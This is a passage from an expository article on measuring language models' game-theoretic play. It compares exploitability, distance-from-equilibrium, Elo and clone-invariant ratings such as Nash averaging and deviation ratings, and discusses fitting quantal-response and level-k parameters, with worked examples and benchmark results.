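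In a further test, the researchers hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding moves that a sensible player would rule out. The model trained on solver answers succeeded on 95% of these, but on only about 1% of ordinary 12×12 games. When the researchers instead surrounded a 3×3 game with random payoffs, which changes the equilibrium, the model succeeded on 6%. The model therefore seems to have learned to discard bad moves and solve the remaining game if it is small.

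This is good evidence that training can teach approximate computation. The evidence that the original model relied on recall is weaker, because the anonymous games also had unfamiliar payoffs and required a strict output format. A larger model that the researchers tried gave a valid answer only 8% of the time. A result for one 9-billion-parameter model also doesn't show that the strongest models can't compute equilibria.

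Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, ran a cleaner test by changing the wording of the prisoner's dilemma while keeping its payoffs. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Three older models of 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round when they had to answer immediately. Removing the game's name made no difference, but the models no longer cooperated in every round when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect". The wording of a game can therefore lead a model away from equilibrium as well as help it recall one.

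A model can also compute an equilibrium without playing it. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six current models play a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes and examined a sample of their reasoning. In all of their sampled replies, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out the equilibrium mix, then found a reason to choose one move instead of randomizing. Nie and colleagues asked for probabilities, so their test would have missed this failure.

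### Measuring it from a limited number of moves

An evaluator who has only a record of moves must estimate the player's mix, and the errors don't cancel out, because an error in either direction makes Steady look exploitable. Suppose Steady plays 25 rounds. On average it chooses A ten times, which gives the correct estimate of 0.4. If it chooses A 12 times, the estimate is 0.48 and its apparent exploitability is 2 × 0.08 = 0.16. If it chooses A 8 times, the estimate is 0.32 and its apparent exploitability is 3 × 0.08 = 0.24.

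Averaged over all possible samples, the bias is roughly

(2 + 3) × 0.4 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 25) ≈ 0.2

The 2 and 3 are the losses from erring in each direction, and the square root is the standard error. The 0.4 comes from the bell curve, not from Steady's mix, and converts the standard error to the average error on one side. Steady therefore appears to give away about 0.2 a round, as much as the game is worth, even though it gives away nothing. Cutting this bias to 0.02 would take about 2,400 moves.

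Leaning's estimate is barely affected, because chance rarely moves its observed mix across 0.4. After 25 moves the two players average about 0.2 and 0.4, so the gap between them appears to be half its real size. The bias is worst for the players closest to equilibrium, so it matters more as models improve. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, trace the bias to the step that picks the best reply. That step selects the largest of several noisy payoffs, which tends to be an overestimate.

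One remedy is to choose the best reply using half of the moves and score it on the other half. For Steady this gives the correct average of zero, since every reply does equally well against it. For Leaning it gives about 0.34, slightly too low, because a sample of 12 moves points to the wrong reply about 6% of the time.

Foster used this method after giving the models a random-number tool. An opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more against Qwen3.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5 than at equilibrium. The gains against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were indistinguishable from zero. The models didn't always use the tool. Gemma 4 drew a random number in only 7% of its decisions in the games with unequal prizes.

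Pooling moves can also cause the opposite error and hide a weakness. In the version of Foster's game where 50/50 is the equilibrium for both players, Gemma 4 without the tool chose the first-listed move in all 1,440 replies as Row. Foster listed each move first half the time, so the pooled mix was exactly 50/50 and its distance from equilibrium was zero, even though anyone who knew the order of the options could have predicted every choice.

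A model's moves can also follow a predictable pattern that overall frequencies don't show. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found pairs of models that alternated between two moves and matched the equilibrium frequencies perfectly, while one player won every round. Neither distance from equilibrium nor exploitability would detect this if computed from overall frequencies. Evaluators have to estimate the mix of moves separately for each situation the model can recognise, including its previous moves. This leaves fewer observations for each estimate and makes the sampling bias worse.

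### Finding the best reply in large games

The small game has only two replies to check. In a game with many turns, finding an exact best reply requires searching the whole tree of possible play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, put two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at roughly 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for any computer to search. With language models, the search would also require querying the model in every situation that could arise.

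Exact exploitability figures therefore exist mostly for small games. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, tested game-playing programs in more than 400 games but measured exploitability in only three: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. In the other games, they ranked the programs by match results.

The usual substitute is to train an opponent to beat the player. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more. Timbers and colleagues tested their trained attacker on simple poker strategies with known exploitability. It reached 99% of the true figure against a player who acts at random, but only 69% against one who always calls. An older method built on poker knowledge reached 65% against the random player and 99% against the caller.

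An approximate attack can prove that a strategy is weak but can't prove that it is safe. Comparing players is also risky, because the attack may come closer to one player's true exploitability than to the other's. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), the average reward of trained attackers against a Liar's Poker program fell from about 1.0 to 0.25 units a round as the program gained experience. The program probably became harder to exploit, but its weaknesses could also have just become harder for those attackers to find.

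Even exact exploitability can fail to separate a strong player from a weak one. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a player who always resigns, because both lose every game to a perfect opponent. They suggest also reporting how much training an attacker needs before it wins. This would easily separate the two players.

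### More than one equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibrium strategies guarantee the same value, so they all have zero exploitability. But a strategy's distance from equilibrium depends on which equilibrium the solver returned. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that their distance scores leave out other equilibria and penalise moves that are just as valuable as the reference move.

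The problem is much worse outside zero-sum games. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each must swerve left or right, and they avoid a crash only if both choose the same side. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria. If one driver goes left and the other right, they crash, even though each move belongs to an equilibrium. A metric that checks separately whether each driver's move matches an equilibrium would give both full marks.

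Benchmarks handle games with several equilibria in different ways. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat both players' mixed strategies as a pair and measure its distance to the nearest equilibrium. This avoids marking a good outcome as wrong, but it can't show whether the players settled on the better equilibrium. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests teams in games with shared interests and uses the worst symmetric equilibrium as its reference point. A team can beat that reference and miss an equilibrium with a higher payoff for every member. Equilibria can also be hard to find. In a four-player game that Gemp and colleagues tried, only one of seven standard solvers found any equilibrium within an hour.

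An evaluator can calculate regret without a reference equilibrium by comparing each player's payoff with the best it could have got if the others' moves stayed fixed. When the drivers crash, each could have avoided it by switching sides, so both have positive regret. But low regret isn't always desirable. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5. The models that always cooperated were as far from equilibrium as possible, with a regret of 2 each, but they earned three times the equilibrium payoff.

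### Unknown or merely ranked payoffs

All of these measures assume that the evaluator knows what each outcome is worth to each player, but in a real negotiation the payoffs are usually estimates. The stability theorem shows that if every payoff is correct to within δ, the exploitability of a given pair of strategies is correct to within 2δ. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) similarly bounds the true exploitability of a computed solution by the solver's error plus a term for errors in the payoffs. These bounds may be too wide to be useful. In the small game, an error of 0.1 in the payoffs allows an error of 0.2 in exploitability, which is as large as the value of the game.

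*Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) defines equilibrium for cases where people can only rank the outcomes. It treats the choice of a best reply as an election. Each possible move by the opponent counts as a vote that ranks the player's own options, weighted by how often the opponent makes that move.

In the small game, suppose Column plays A 45% of the time. Row prefers A when Column plays A and B when Column plays B, so B wins under majority rule by 55% to 45%. But A has an expected payoff of 2 × 0.45 − 0.55 = 0.35 a round, and B only 0.10. Majority rule therefore selects the worse move, because a ranking doesn't include the fact that winning with A has twice the payoff. If both players reason this way, the equilibrium becomes 50/50, which has an exploitability of 0.2 once the real payoffs are known.

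Without payoffs, an evaluator can't measure how much a player gave up. Gemp and colleagues offer several substitutes, such as the share of the opponents' moves that would have to change before a strategy became a best reply. An evaluator can also check whether anyone could have obtained a result they preferred. In data from 115 small-group elections, about 30% of the groups were in equilibrium by this standard. In the others, at least one person would have done better by changing their vote or their willingness to stand.

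### A verdict on the three measures

| Measure | Robustness | Interpretability | Operational meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | Poor, since tiny payoff changes or another choice of equilibrium can reverse it | Simple to explain, but treats costly and harmless mistakes alike | Weak unless one move is clearly best |
| Distance from the equilibrium mix | Better for a fixed reference, but jumps if the reference does | Clear as the share of probability that would have to move | Weak, since equal distances can have different costs |
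| Exploitability | Good under small payoff changes, but biased upwards in small samples | Clear in units of payoff per round | Strong in zero-sum games with an exact best reply, where it bounds expected losses |

Exploitability is the best of the three for small zero-sum games with known payoffs. Evaluators should report it before dividing by the payoff range, state whether they sum or average it over the players, and score the best reply on moves they didn't use to choose it. A comparison with random play helps readers judge how large the number is. Kingston and colleagues made this comparison using regret, for three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters in 180 combinations of model, memory setting, game and opponent. The models did clearly better than random play in 100 combinations and clearly worse in 39.

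Distance is more useful for diagnosis, because it can show which moves a model overuses. In games where players share interests, evaluators should report payoffs alongside regret, since two models can have no regret and still reach an outcome that is worse for both than another possible outcome.

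## What do wins, winnings and ratings tell us?

In most games worth testing, nobody can compute the equilibrium or an exact best reply, so evaluators let models play each other and record the results. They can report how often a player wins (its win rate), how much it wins on average (its margin), or a rating fitted to all the results. Each of these numbers depends on both the player and the pool of opponents.

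The small game shows why. In the table below, Steady and Leaning each play Row against three Column players, who choose A with different probabilities. Row wins a round when both players choose the same letter.

| Column's chance of A | Steady's winnings per round | Leaning's winnings per round | Steady's win rate | Leaning's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 56% | 44% |
| 45% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 51% | 49% |
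| 80% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 44% | 56% |

Steady earns 0.20 against everyone, while Leaning earns q − 0.2 against a Column player who chooses A with probability q. Leaning therefore earns more than Steady against a pool of opponents that plays A more than 40% of the time on average, and less if the average is below 40%. An evaluator who finds that Leaning is the better player is right, but only about opponents like those in the test.

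Win rate and margin can also rank players differently on the same matches. Against the second opponent, Leaning earns more but Steady wins more rounds, because matching on A is worth 2 and matching on B is worth 1. Win rate is the natural choice for a contest like chess, where every win counts the same, and margin is better for trading or bargaining.

### How Elo ratings work

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess players. It gives each player one number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts the first player's chance of winning:

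P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has a 64% chance, rising to 76% at 200 points and 91% at 400. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. As in item response theory, only differences matter, so a rating of 1,500 is meaningful only relative to the other players' ratings.

Statisticians know the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. To fit it, a program searches for ratings at which every player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Many leaderboards instead update ratings after each match:

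new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is often 16 or 32. With steps this small, a rating can stay far from the value that fits the results. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used K = 32 for a war game between language models. Kimi K2 Thinking won all its turn-based matches and ended with a rating of 1,149. The runner-up had 1,123, so the formula gave the undefeated model only a 54% chance of beating the runner-up. A full fit has the opposite problem, because an undefeated player's rating would grow without limit, for the same reason that perfect scores cause trouble in the Epoch index.

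Li and colleagues also report a version that multiplies each rating update by a bonus for winning quickly and with few losses. The bonus reflects something about the quality of play, but the gap between two ratings no longer predicts the chance of winning. Suppose two players each win half their matches, and one player's wins count double because they are more decisive. The ratings settle 120 points apart. Under the Elo formula, that gap corresponds to a 67% chance of winning for the higher-rated player, who actually wins 50% of the time.

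A model's rank depends on the conditions of play as well as the scoring formula. When the same war game ran in real time, Kimi K2 Thinking fell from first of 14 models to 17th of 18, apparently because it took too long to think, although some of its opponents had also changed.

Anchoring ratings to opponents outside the pool makes them less dependent on which models are in it. *LLM CHESS* (2025) treats the ratings of chess engines as fixed and finds the rating at which a language model's predicted score against those engines equals its actual score. Adding another language model then doesn't change the other models' ratings, though choosing different engines still can.

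### GENSTRAT: strength in chips

*GENSTRAT* rates models by margin, and its developers checked the rating more thoroughly than most. It generates two-player, zero-sum card games by combining parts such as hidden hands, betting rounds, auctions and secret simultaneous choices. In one game, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight, may peek at an opponent's card at a 50% risk of paying a chip, and loses three points at the end for every King. The researchers accepted 2,000 of 12,351 generated games, rejecting those too long or too lopsided, and picked 50 that differed from each other as much as possible. Anyone can generate new games, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised their solutions.

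The researchers describe each game on five axes, which they measured by simulating simple players before looking at any language model's results:

- **State space** is the number of different situations a player can meet.
- **Temporal contingency** is how much the comparison between moves depends on unseen cards and later play.
- **Opponent dependence** is how much that comparison depends on who the opponent is.
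- **Private information** is how much a player gains by planning around its own cards.
- **Precision** is how much a player loses by choosing a move close to the best one.

Twelve models then played 40,412 matches. In each pairing they swapped seats, so that neither gained from a better starting position. They had no memory of earlier deals and no information about who they were playing. The researchers fitted a strength α to each model so that

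expected margin = α₁ − α₂

with all twelve strengths adding up to zero. GPT-6 Astra came first at +0.72, followed by GPT-5.4 at +0.64 and two Gemini models at +0.63. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at +0.45, and Llama 3.3 70B came last at −2.56. The margins of error of the top four overlap, so the tournament has no clear winner.

A margin is one player's gain minus the other's, so a player who wins 3 chips from the other has a margin of 6. The gap of 3.28 between Astra and Llama therefore means that Astra should win about 1.6 chips per deal from Llama. When the two played each other, the margin was 3.20, very close to the predicted 3.28.

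The ranking barely depends on which games are included. Leaving out one game at a time gave an average Kendall's tau of 0.956 with the full ranking, equivalent to reversing one or two of the 66 pairs of models. Rankings from five random games had a median rank correlation of 0.89 with the full one. Ranking by wins instead of chips changed the order more. The correlation between those two rankings was only 0.77, because counting wins favours models that win often but by little, as with Steady and Leaning. The researchers had told the models to maximise chips, which is a good reason to rank by chips, but a reader who sees only "strongest player" wouldn't know that the order depends on this choice.

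Chip margins also respond to real differences in ability. Giving models more time to reason raised their winnings in all four model families tested, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips, though only one of the increases was statistically clear. Harder games separated the models better. The spread from best to worst was 3.3 chips on all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight hardest. This comparison is partly circular because the researchers fitted their difficulty score to the models' results. However, the spread was still 5.2 chips on the eight games with the most temporal contingency, which is measured without using those results. Larger stakes also explain some of the increase. After adjusting for them, the spread on the hardest games falls from 1.7 to 1.35 times the overall spread.

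The researchers could solve 27 of the games and had ten models play against the equilibrium. The five leading models broke even, at −0.004 chips a deal with an interval from −0.24 to +0.28, while the three weakest lost 0.88. A model can break even against the equilibrium and still have habits that an opponent could exploit. GPT-6 Astra, for example, nearly always repeated one answer where the equilibrium mixes answers. In these games, an opponent who knew about that habit could gain only about 0.02 chips a deal from it, if Astra's other moves were at equilibrium. The games on which models differ most are too large to solve on one machine, so the only way to rank models on those games is to have them play each other.

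The best evidence that the strengths are meaningful is that they predict results in games outside the benchmark. The researchers generated ten new games and recorded their predictions before any match. The predicted order had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the observed order. On ten card games without betting, the correlation was 0.83. On six purpose-built games, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for individual games, and pooling all six gave 0.95.

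High correlations are easier to get when models differ as much as Llama 3.3 and GPT-6 Astra do. LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, also had a correlation of 0.75 with the 50-game ranking. With the LMArena score held fixed, the benchmark still predicted results on the six new games, but the interval on that correlation was very wide (0.34 to 1.00). A model's rank in a single game can also differ from its overall rank. Claude Fable 5.1 came first of ten on the board game and eighth on one of the card games. The strengths are therefore a better guide to results across many games than to results on any one game.

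Strengths measured against language models also predicted results against other opponents. When five of the models played fixed programs whose strategies they could read, each extra chip of strength came with about one extra chip of margin (1.10, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.41). But because every match was a single deal, the tournament couldn't measure how well a model learns an opponent's habits over time.

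### One rating for social games

Card games leave out persuasion, alliances and compromise. To include them, *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) had eight models play 928 games with two to five players. In every round, the models exchanged messages, then privately predicted each other's moves, then acted. The five kinds of game involved forming coalitions, agreeing on a schedule, sharing a limited resource, eliminating rivals, and choosing the highest number that nobody else chose.

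Comparing players within a match can be unfair in games like these, because one uncooperative player may lower everyone's score, including its own. The researchers therefore also compared models that played in separate matches of the same game against identical opponents.

The fitted Elo ratings ranged from 1,420 for Mistral Small to 1,603 for GPT-5. A gap of 183 predicts that GPT-5 will do better than Mistral Small 74% of the time. Mistral Small actually did better about a quarter of the time, so the prediction holds for this pair. This is a weak test because the ratings were fitted to the same games.

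The researchers also measured how well the ratings predict individual results, using the AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen win higher than a randomly chosen loss. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With one rating per model, the AUC was 0.67. Adding a separate adjustment for each kind of game raised it only to 0.69, and allowing each model up to seven hidden skills produced values between 0.67 and 0.70.

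An AUC as low as 0.67 is little evidence against the ratings, because the models are closely matched and even perfect ratings can't reliably predict which of two near-equal models will win. If all pairs met equally often and every result followed the Elo formula exactly, ratings this close together would give an AUC of only about 0.64.

Measures of behaviour, such as how much a model's messages influenced others and how predictable its moves were, gave much better predictions, with an AUC of 0.75. Weighting these measures differently for each kind of game raised it to 0.82. The researchers tested this on models they had left out of the fit, so the measures weren't just a way of identifying the models. But they took the measures from the same matches whose results they predicted. A model that persuades everyone during a match will probably do well in that match, but nobody can know beforehand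 that it will persuade everyone. The 0.82 therefore helps explain why models win, but the 0.67 is the relevant figure for a user choosing a model in advance.

A single rating can also hide differences between games. GPT-5 leads Qwen3-235B by 52 points overall, which makes it a 57% favourite, but in the scheduling game Qwen leads by 106 points and is a 65% favourite.

### Cycles that no single number can describe

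Elo assumes that differences in skill add up along a single scale. If A beats B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If B also beats C with odds of 3 to 1, the formula predicts that A beats C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Rock-paper-scissors violates this assumption. All three moves get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pairing, although the result is always certain.

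*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports a cycle among real Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. The paper also presents an extended version of Elo that gives each player extra numbers to describe cycles. It picked the right favourite in all three pairings, but readers can no longer compare two players by subtracting one number from another.

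Cycles among current language models look much less serious. *Game Arena* (2026) found none in its full results for Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and accusations, and several voting methods gave the same ranking as Elo. Samples of 1,000 games from the same data contained about two cycles each, so a cycle in a small tournament is often noise. The *GENSTRAT* results include one such cycle. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.84, Fable beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.06, and Gemini beat Astra by 0.05. Neither of the two small margins is statistically distinguishable from zero.

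### What copies do to a rating

Suppose a second rock joins rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth +1 and a loss −1. Averaging each move's results against all four moves gives:

| Move | Against rock | Against second rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (either copy) | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

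Before the second rock joined, all three averages were zero. Adding it raised paper's average and lowered that of scissors, although neither move changed. Elo ratings fitted to these results are also misleading. They put paper 183 points above scissors, which gives paper a 74% chance of beating scissors, even though paper always loses that matchup.

Copies of a player can distort ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. An Elo fit to these three players predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because the many close matches against B outweigh the one lopsided pairing.

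A language model leaderboard may include near-identical versions of one model or many similar prompts. Anyone can submit prompts to an open leaderboard, so a developer could raise a model's rating by repeatedly submitting the kind it is good at. A rating method is clone invariant if adding a copy of a model or prompt gives the copy the same rating as the original and leaves every other rating unchanged.

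### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed the first clone-invariant method of this kind, Nash averaging. It treats the table of results as a new game in which two imaginary players each pick an agent, and each player's payoff is their agent's result against the other player's agent. The evaluator finds the equilibrium of this game, or the most evenly spread one if there are several, and rates each agent by its average result against the equilibrium mix of agents.

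With two rocks, the equilibrium assigns probability ⅓ to paper, ⅓ to scissors, and ⅓ to the two rocks combined. Paper's average score against this mix is ⅓ − ⅓ = 0, and every other move also averages 0. Adding a hundred more rocks would only split rock's third among more copies.

Nash averaging guarantees this for any two-player zero-sum table, but it produces many ties, because every agent in the equilibrium mix gets the same rating. It would also give Steady and Leaning the same rating, 0.20, because both earn that against an equilibrium Column player. Nash averaging protects only against copies. If both rocks left the pool, scissors would beat everything that remained, and paper's rating would fall from 0 to −1.

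Evaluators can also apply the method to models and tasks. One imaginary player picks a model to get a high score, and the other picks a task to keep the score low. Suppose model X scores 90, 90 and 40 on three tasks, and model Y scores 60, 60 and 50. The second player always picks the third task, so only that task affects the ratings. X gets 40 and Y gets 50, although X's average is 73 and Y's is 57. Lanctot and colleagues object to this filtering of tasks. They add that the method needs scores that are comparable across tasks and can be very sensitive to which agents are included.

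### A game between models and prompts

Comparing chatbots involves two models and a prompt, so a two-player game doesn't quite fit. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use three players:

1. A "king" and a "rebel" each pick a model, and a third player picks a prompt.
2. A judge compares the two models' answers. The king's payoff runs from −1 to +1, and the rebel gets the opposite. If both pick the same model, the rebel gets −1, which pushes it to find a different challenger.
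3. The prompt player earns more the further apart the two answers are, so it looks for prompts that separate strong models.
4. The evaluator finds an equilibrium of this game. A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change if the king always picked that model while the others kept to their equilibrium mixes.

Ratings are therefore zero or negative, and a model at zero is as good a choice for the king as any.

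A game like this can have many equilibria, which would give different ratings. The method selects one by starting from an even spread over all options and gradually making the players more responsive to payoffs. Copies of an option would distort that starting point. If option B appears four times and option A once, an even spread puts 80% of the weight on B. The method therefore uses a measure of spread that counts identical options as one, which restores the split to 50/50.

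They tested this with 17 models and 500 prompts. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank dropped sharply once there were 250 copies, but its equilibrium rank stayed first even with 500 copies. The ordinary measure of spread did not protect against copying in this way. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its first place means little, but the fact that its rank stayed stable when prompts were copied is still good evidence for the method.

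The guarantee covers only exact copies. Near-copies change the ratings, though the researchers found that the change was gradual. The ratings also no longer reflect typical use, because they depend largely on a small set of prompts that separate the leading models.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the choice of rating affects what developers build. In a simulation, each new model had to top the ratings. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skill the prompts tested most, while equilibrium ratings led to more rounded models. Real developers have goals besides leaderboards, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

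### Deviation ratings

Selecting one equilibrium among many is awkward, and Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, found a way to avoid it. Imagine a coordinator who draws a combination of choices, such as two models and a task, and tells each player what to pick. The method then works as follows:

1. For each option, calculate how much its player would gain on average by ignoring the coordinator and always choosing that option.
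2. Find the way of drawing combinations that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible.
3. Give the options that prevent it from going any lower that gain as their rating, and fix it.
4. Repeat with the remaining options until each has a rating.

Different ways of drawing combinations may satisfy these steps, but they all produce the same ratings. Copying an option only repeats an existing condition, so the ratings don't change.

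The researchers prove that the ratings always exist, are unique and are clone invariant for any number of players, whether or not the game is zero-sum. An option that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating. In two-player zero-sum games, the method agrees with Nash averaging up to a constant, so rock, paper and scissors get equal ratings however many copies of rock there are.

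On 18 tasks from LiveBench, a general benchmark, the method put four models from 2024 in a tie for first place: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each was especially good at a different task. Marris and colleagues consider the tie appropriate, since ranking models with different strengths requires a view of which strengths matter. That is reasonable, but a company that has to buy one model will still need such a view. A deviation rating also gives an average loss rather than a chance of winning. The loss comes from always picking the model against a mix of opponents and tasks that no user is likely to face.

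### Should repeated prompts count?

Social choice theory, the study of voting, has long treated copied candidates as a problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to its rival. If the ballot lists the restaurant's two floors separately and its supporters split evenly, each floor gets 26% and the rival wins with 48%. Some voting rules avoid this. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that one of them, Ranked Pairs, keeps the same winner when copies of a candidate are added.

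Repeated voters are different, because if a thousand people want the same thing, an election should count every one of their votes. Lanctot and colleagues treat each task or prompt as a voter that ranks the models. They argue that if a method ignores repeated tasks, the evaluator has no way to give important tasks more weight.

They recommend a voting rule called maximal lotteries. For each pair of models, the evaluator counts how many more tasks favour one than the other, treats these margins as payoffs in a zero-sum game, and takes the models in the equilibrium mix as the winners. Removing the winners and repeating the process ranks the rest. Adding a copy of a model doesn't affect the result, but a copied task counts as another vote. Each task only ranks the models, so the evaluator can combine scores in any units but loses information about how much better one model was than another.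 Discarding the size of wins noticeably changed the ranking on *GENSTRAT*'s games.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of social choice theory, but think that open leaderboards need protection from copied prompts as well as copied models. Knowing where the copies came from makes this disagreement easier to settle. Suppose a leaderboard receives 90 spreadsheet prompts, on which model X always beats model Y, and 10 poetry prompts, on which Y always beats X. X wins 90% of the comparisons. A fully clone-invariant rating counts each kind of prompt only once, so the models tie.

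If 90 different people needed help with spreadsheets, the 90% figure is useful to anyone with similar needs, and reporting a tie hides that information. If X's developer submitted all 90 prompts, the tie is closer to the truth. The results are identical in both cases, so no rating formula can distinguish them. A leaderboard's operator can, by limiting how much each user contributes and checking what real users ask for. With those controls, an average over prompts is the more useful score for most readers. Without them, a clone-invariant rating is safer for an open leaderboard, although Marris and colleagues point out that even honest visitors' prompts may not reflect what other users need.

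## Can strategic reasoning be summed up in a fitted parameter?

Winnings and ratings measure how a model fares against a set of opponents, but not how it chooses its moves. One model may lose because it never considers what its opponent will do, and another because it finds the best move but often plays another. Behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play games, has formulas that separate these cases. Researchers fit a formula to a player's choices and report the parameter value that fits best. A parameter that described how a model reasons would be useful because it would also predict the model's play in new games.

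### Two formulas for imperfect players

Quantal response describes a player who usually picks the better move but makes mistakes, especially when the moves are nearly equal. The chance of choosing move a is

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b))

where U(a) is the expected payoff of a and the sum runs over every available move b. The parameter λ sets how sharply choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random. If one of two moves pays 1 point more than the other, the player picks it 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 95% of the time at λ = 3.

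In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this way to the others' actual mix of moves. With λ = 1 in the small game from the first section, Row plays A 49% of the time and Column 39%. As λ rises, both approach the Nash equilibrium rate of 40%.

Level-k models count steps of reasoning instead. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses a standard example in which players pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level 0 averages 50, level 1 guesses 33 and level 2 guesses 22. Reaching the equilibrium guess of 0 would take infinitely many steps.

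In the original experiment, people's first guesses averaged about 37, which makes the winning number about 25. A level-2 player would therefore beat a level-10 player, who guesses about 1. The best depth is one step beyond the opponents', so a deeper reasoner is not always a better player.

### Fitting λ to the small game

If Column plays A with probability q, A earns Row 3q − 1 and B earns 1 − 2q, so A's advantage is 5q − 2. For two moves, the quantal response formula then becomes

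ln(p / (1 − p)) = λ(5q − 2)

where p is Row's chance of playing A. Leaning plays A 60% of the time, so the left side is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, and λ is 0.405 divided by A's advantage. For Steady, who plays A 40% of the time, the left side is −0.405.

| Column's chance of A | A's advantage | Leaning's λ | Steady's λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 0.20 | 0 (floor) |
| 45% | 0.25 | 1.62 | 0 (floor) |
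| 40% (equilibrium) | 0 | No determinate value | No determinate value |
| 20% | −1 | 0 (floor) | 0.41 |

Leaning plays identically in all four rows, yet its fitted λ varies from 0 to 1.62. Against the equilibrium opponent, both moves have the same expected payoff, so every λ predicts a 50/50 split and the data fit every value equally well. Against the last opponent, B is the better move. Matching Leaning's play would require a λ of −0.41, but λ can't be negative, so the fitted value is zero, the value for a player who chooses at random. No opponent can exploit Steady, but its fitted λ is also zero against the first two opponents.

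λ also depends on the unit of payment. Counting the payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies A's advantage by 100, so Leaning's λ against the first opponent falls from 0.20 to 0.002. A λ from a poker game in chips therefore can't be compared with one from an auction in dollars, and an average of the two has no meaning. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) illustrates how large the effect can be. Experiments with people put λ between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. For payoffs of around half a cent, counted in dollars, the same range becomes 800 to 3,200.

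Multiplying λ by the payoff advantage removes the unit. For Leaning against the first opponent, the result is 0.2027 × 2 = 0.405, whether payoffs are in dollars or cents. But 0.405 is the log-odds of a 60/40 split, so it adds no information to the 60% frequency. λ adds information only if it predicts what happens when payoffs change. If A's advantage doubled from 2 to 4, a λ of 0.20 would predict that Leaning plays A 69% of the time. Leaning ignores payoffs, so it would still play A 60% of the time, as the simple frequency predicts.

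### The best case for the approach

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines both ideas in one formula and tests 22 models on 13 small games, with 30 trials per game. The formula treats a model as a mixture of reasoning levels with an average depth τ. At τ = 1.5, for example, 22% of choices come from level 0, 33% from level 1 and 25% from level 2. Each level-k player follows the quantal response formula with λ = γk, where γ is a second fitted parameter that sets precision. In principle, this separates a model that reasons shallowly from one that reasons deeply but chooses erratically.

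The approach doesn't assume that good play means equilibrium play, and its results looked sensible. Three reasoning models led, with OpenAI's o1 first or joint first in six games, o3-mini in seven and DeepSeek-R1 in five. Six models had a greater fitted depth than human participants on a game from an earlier experiment. The researchers also published the precision and quality of fit for the main models, so readers can check how much the depths mean.

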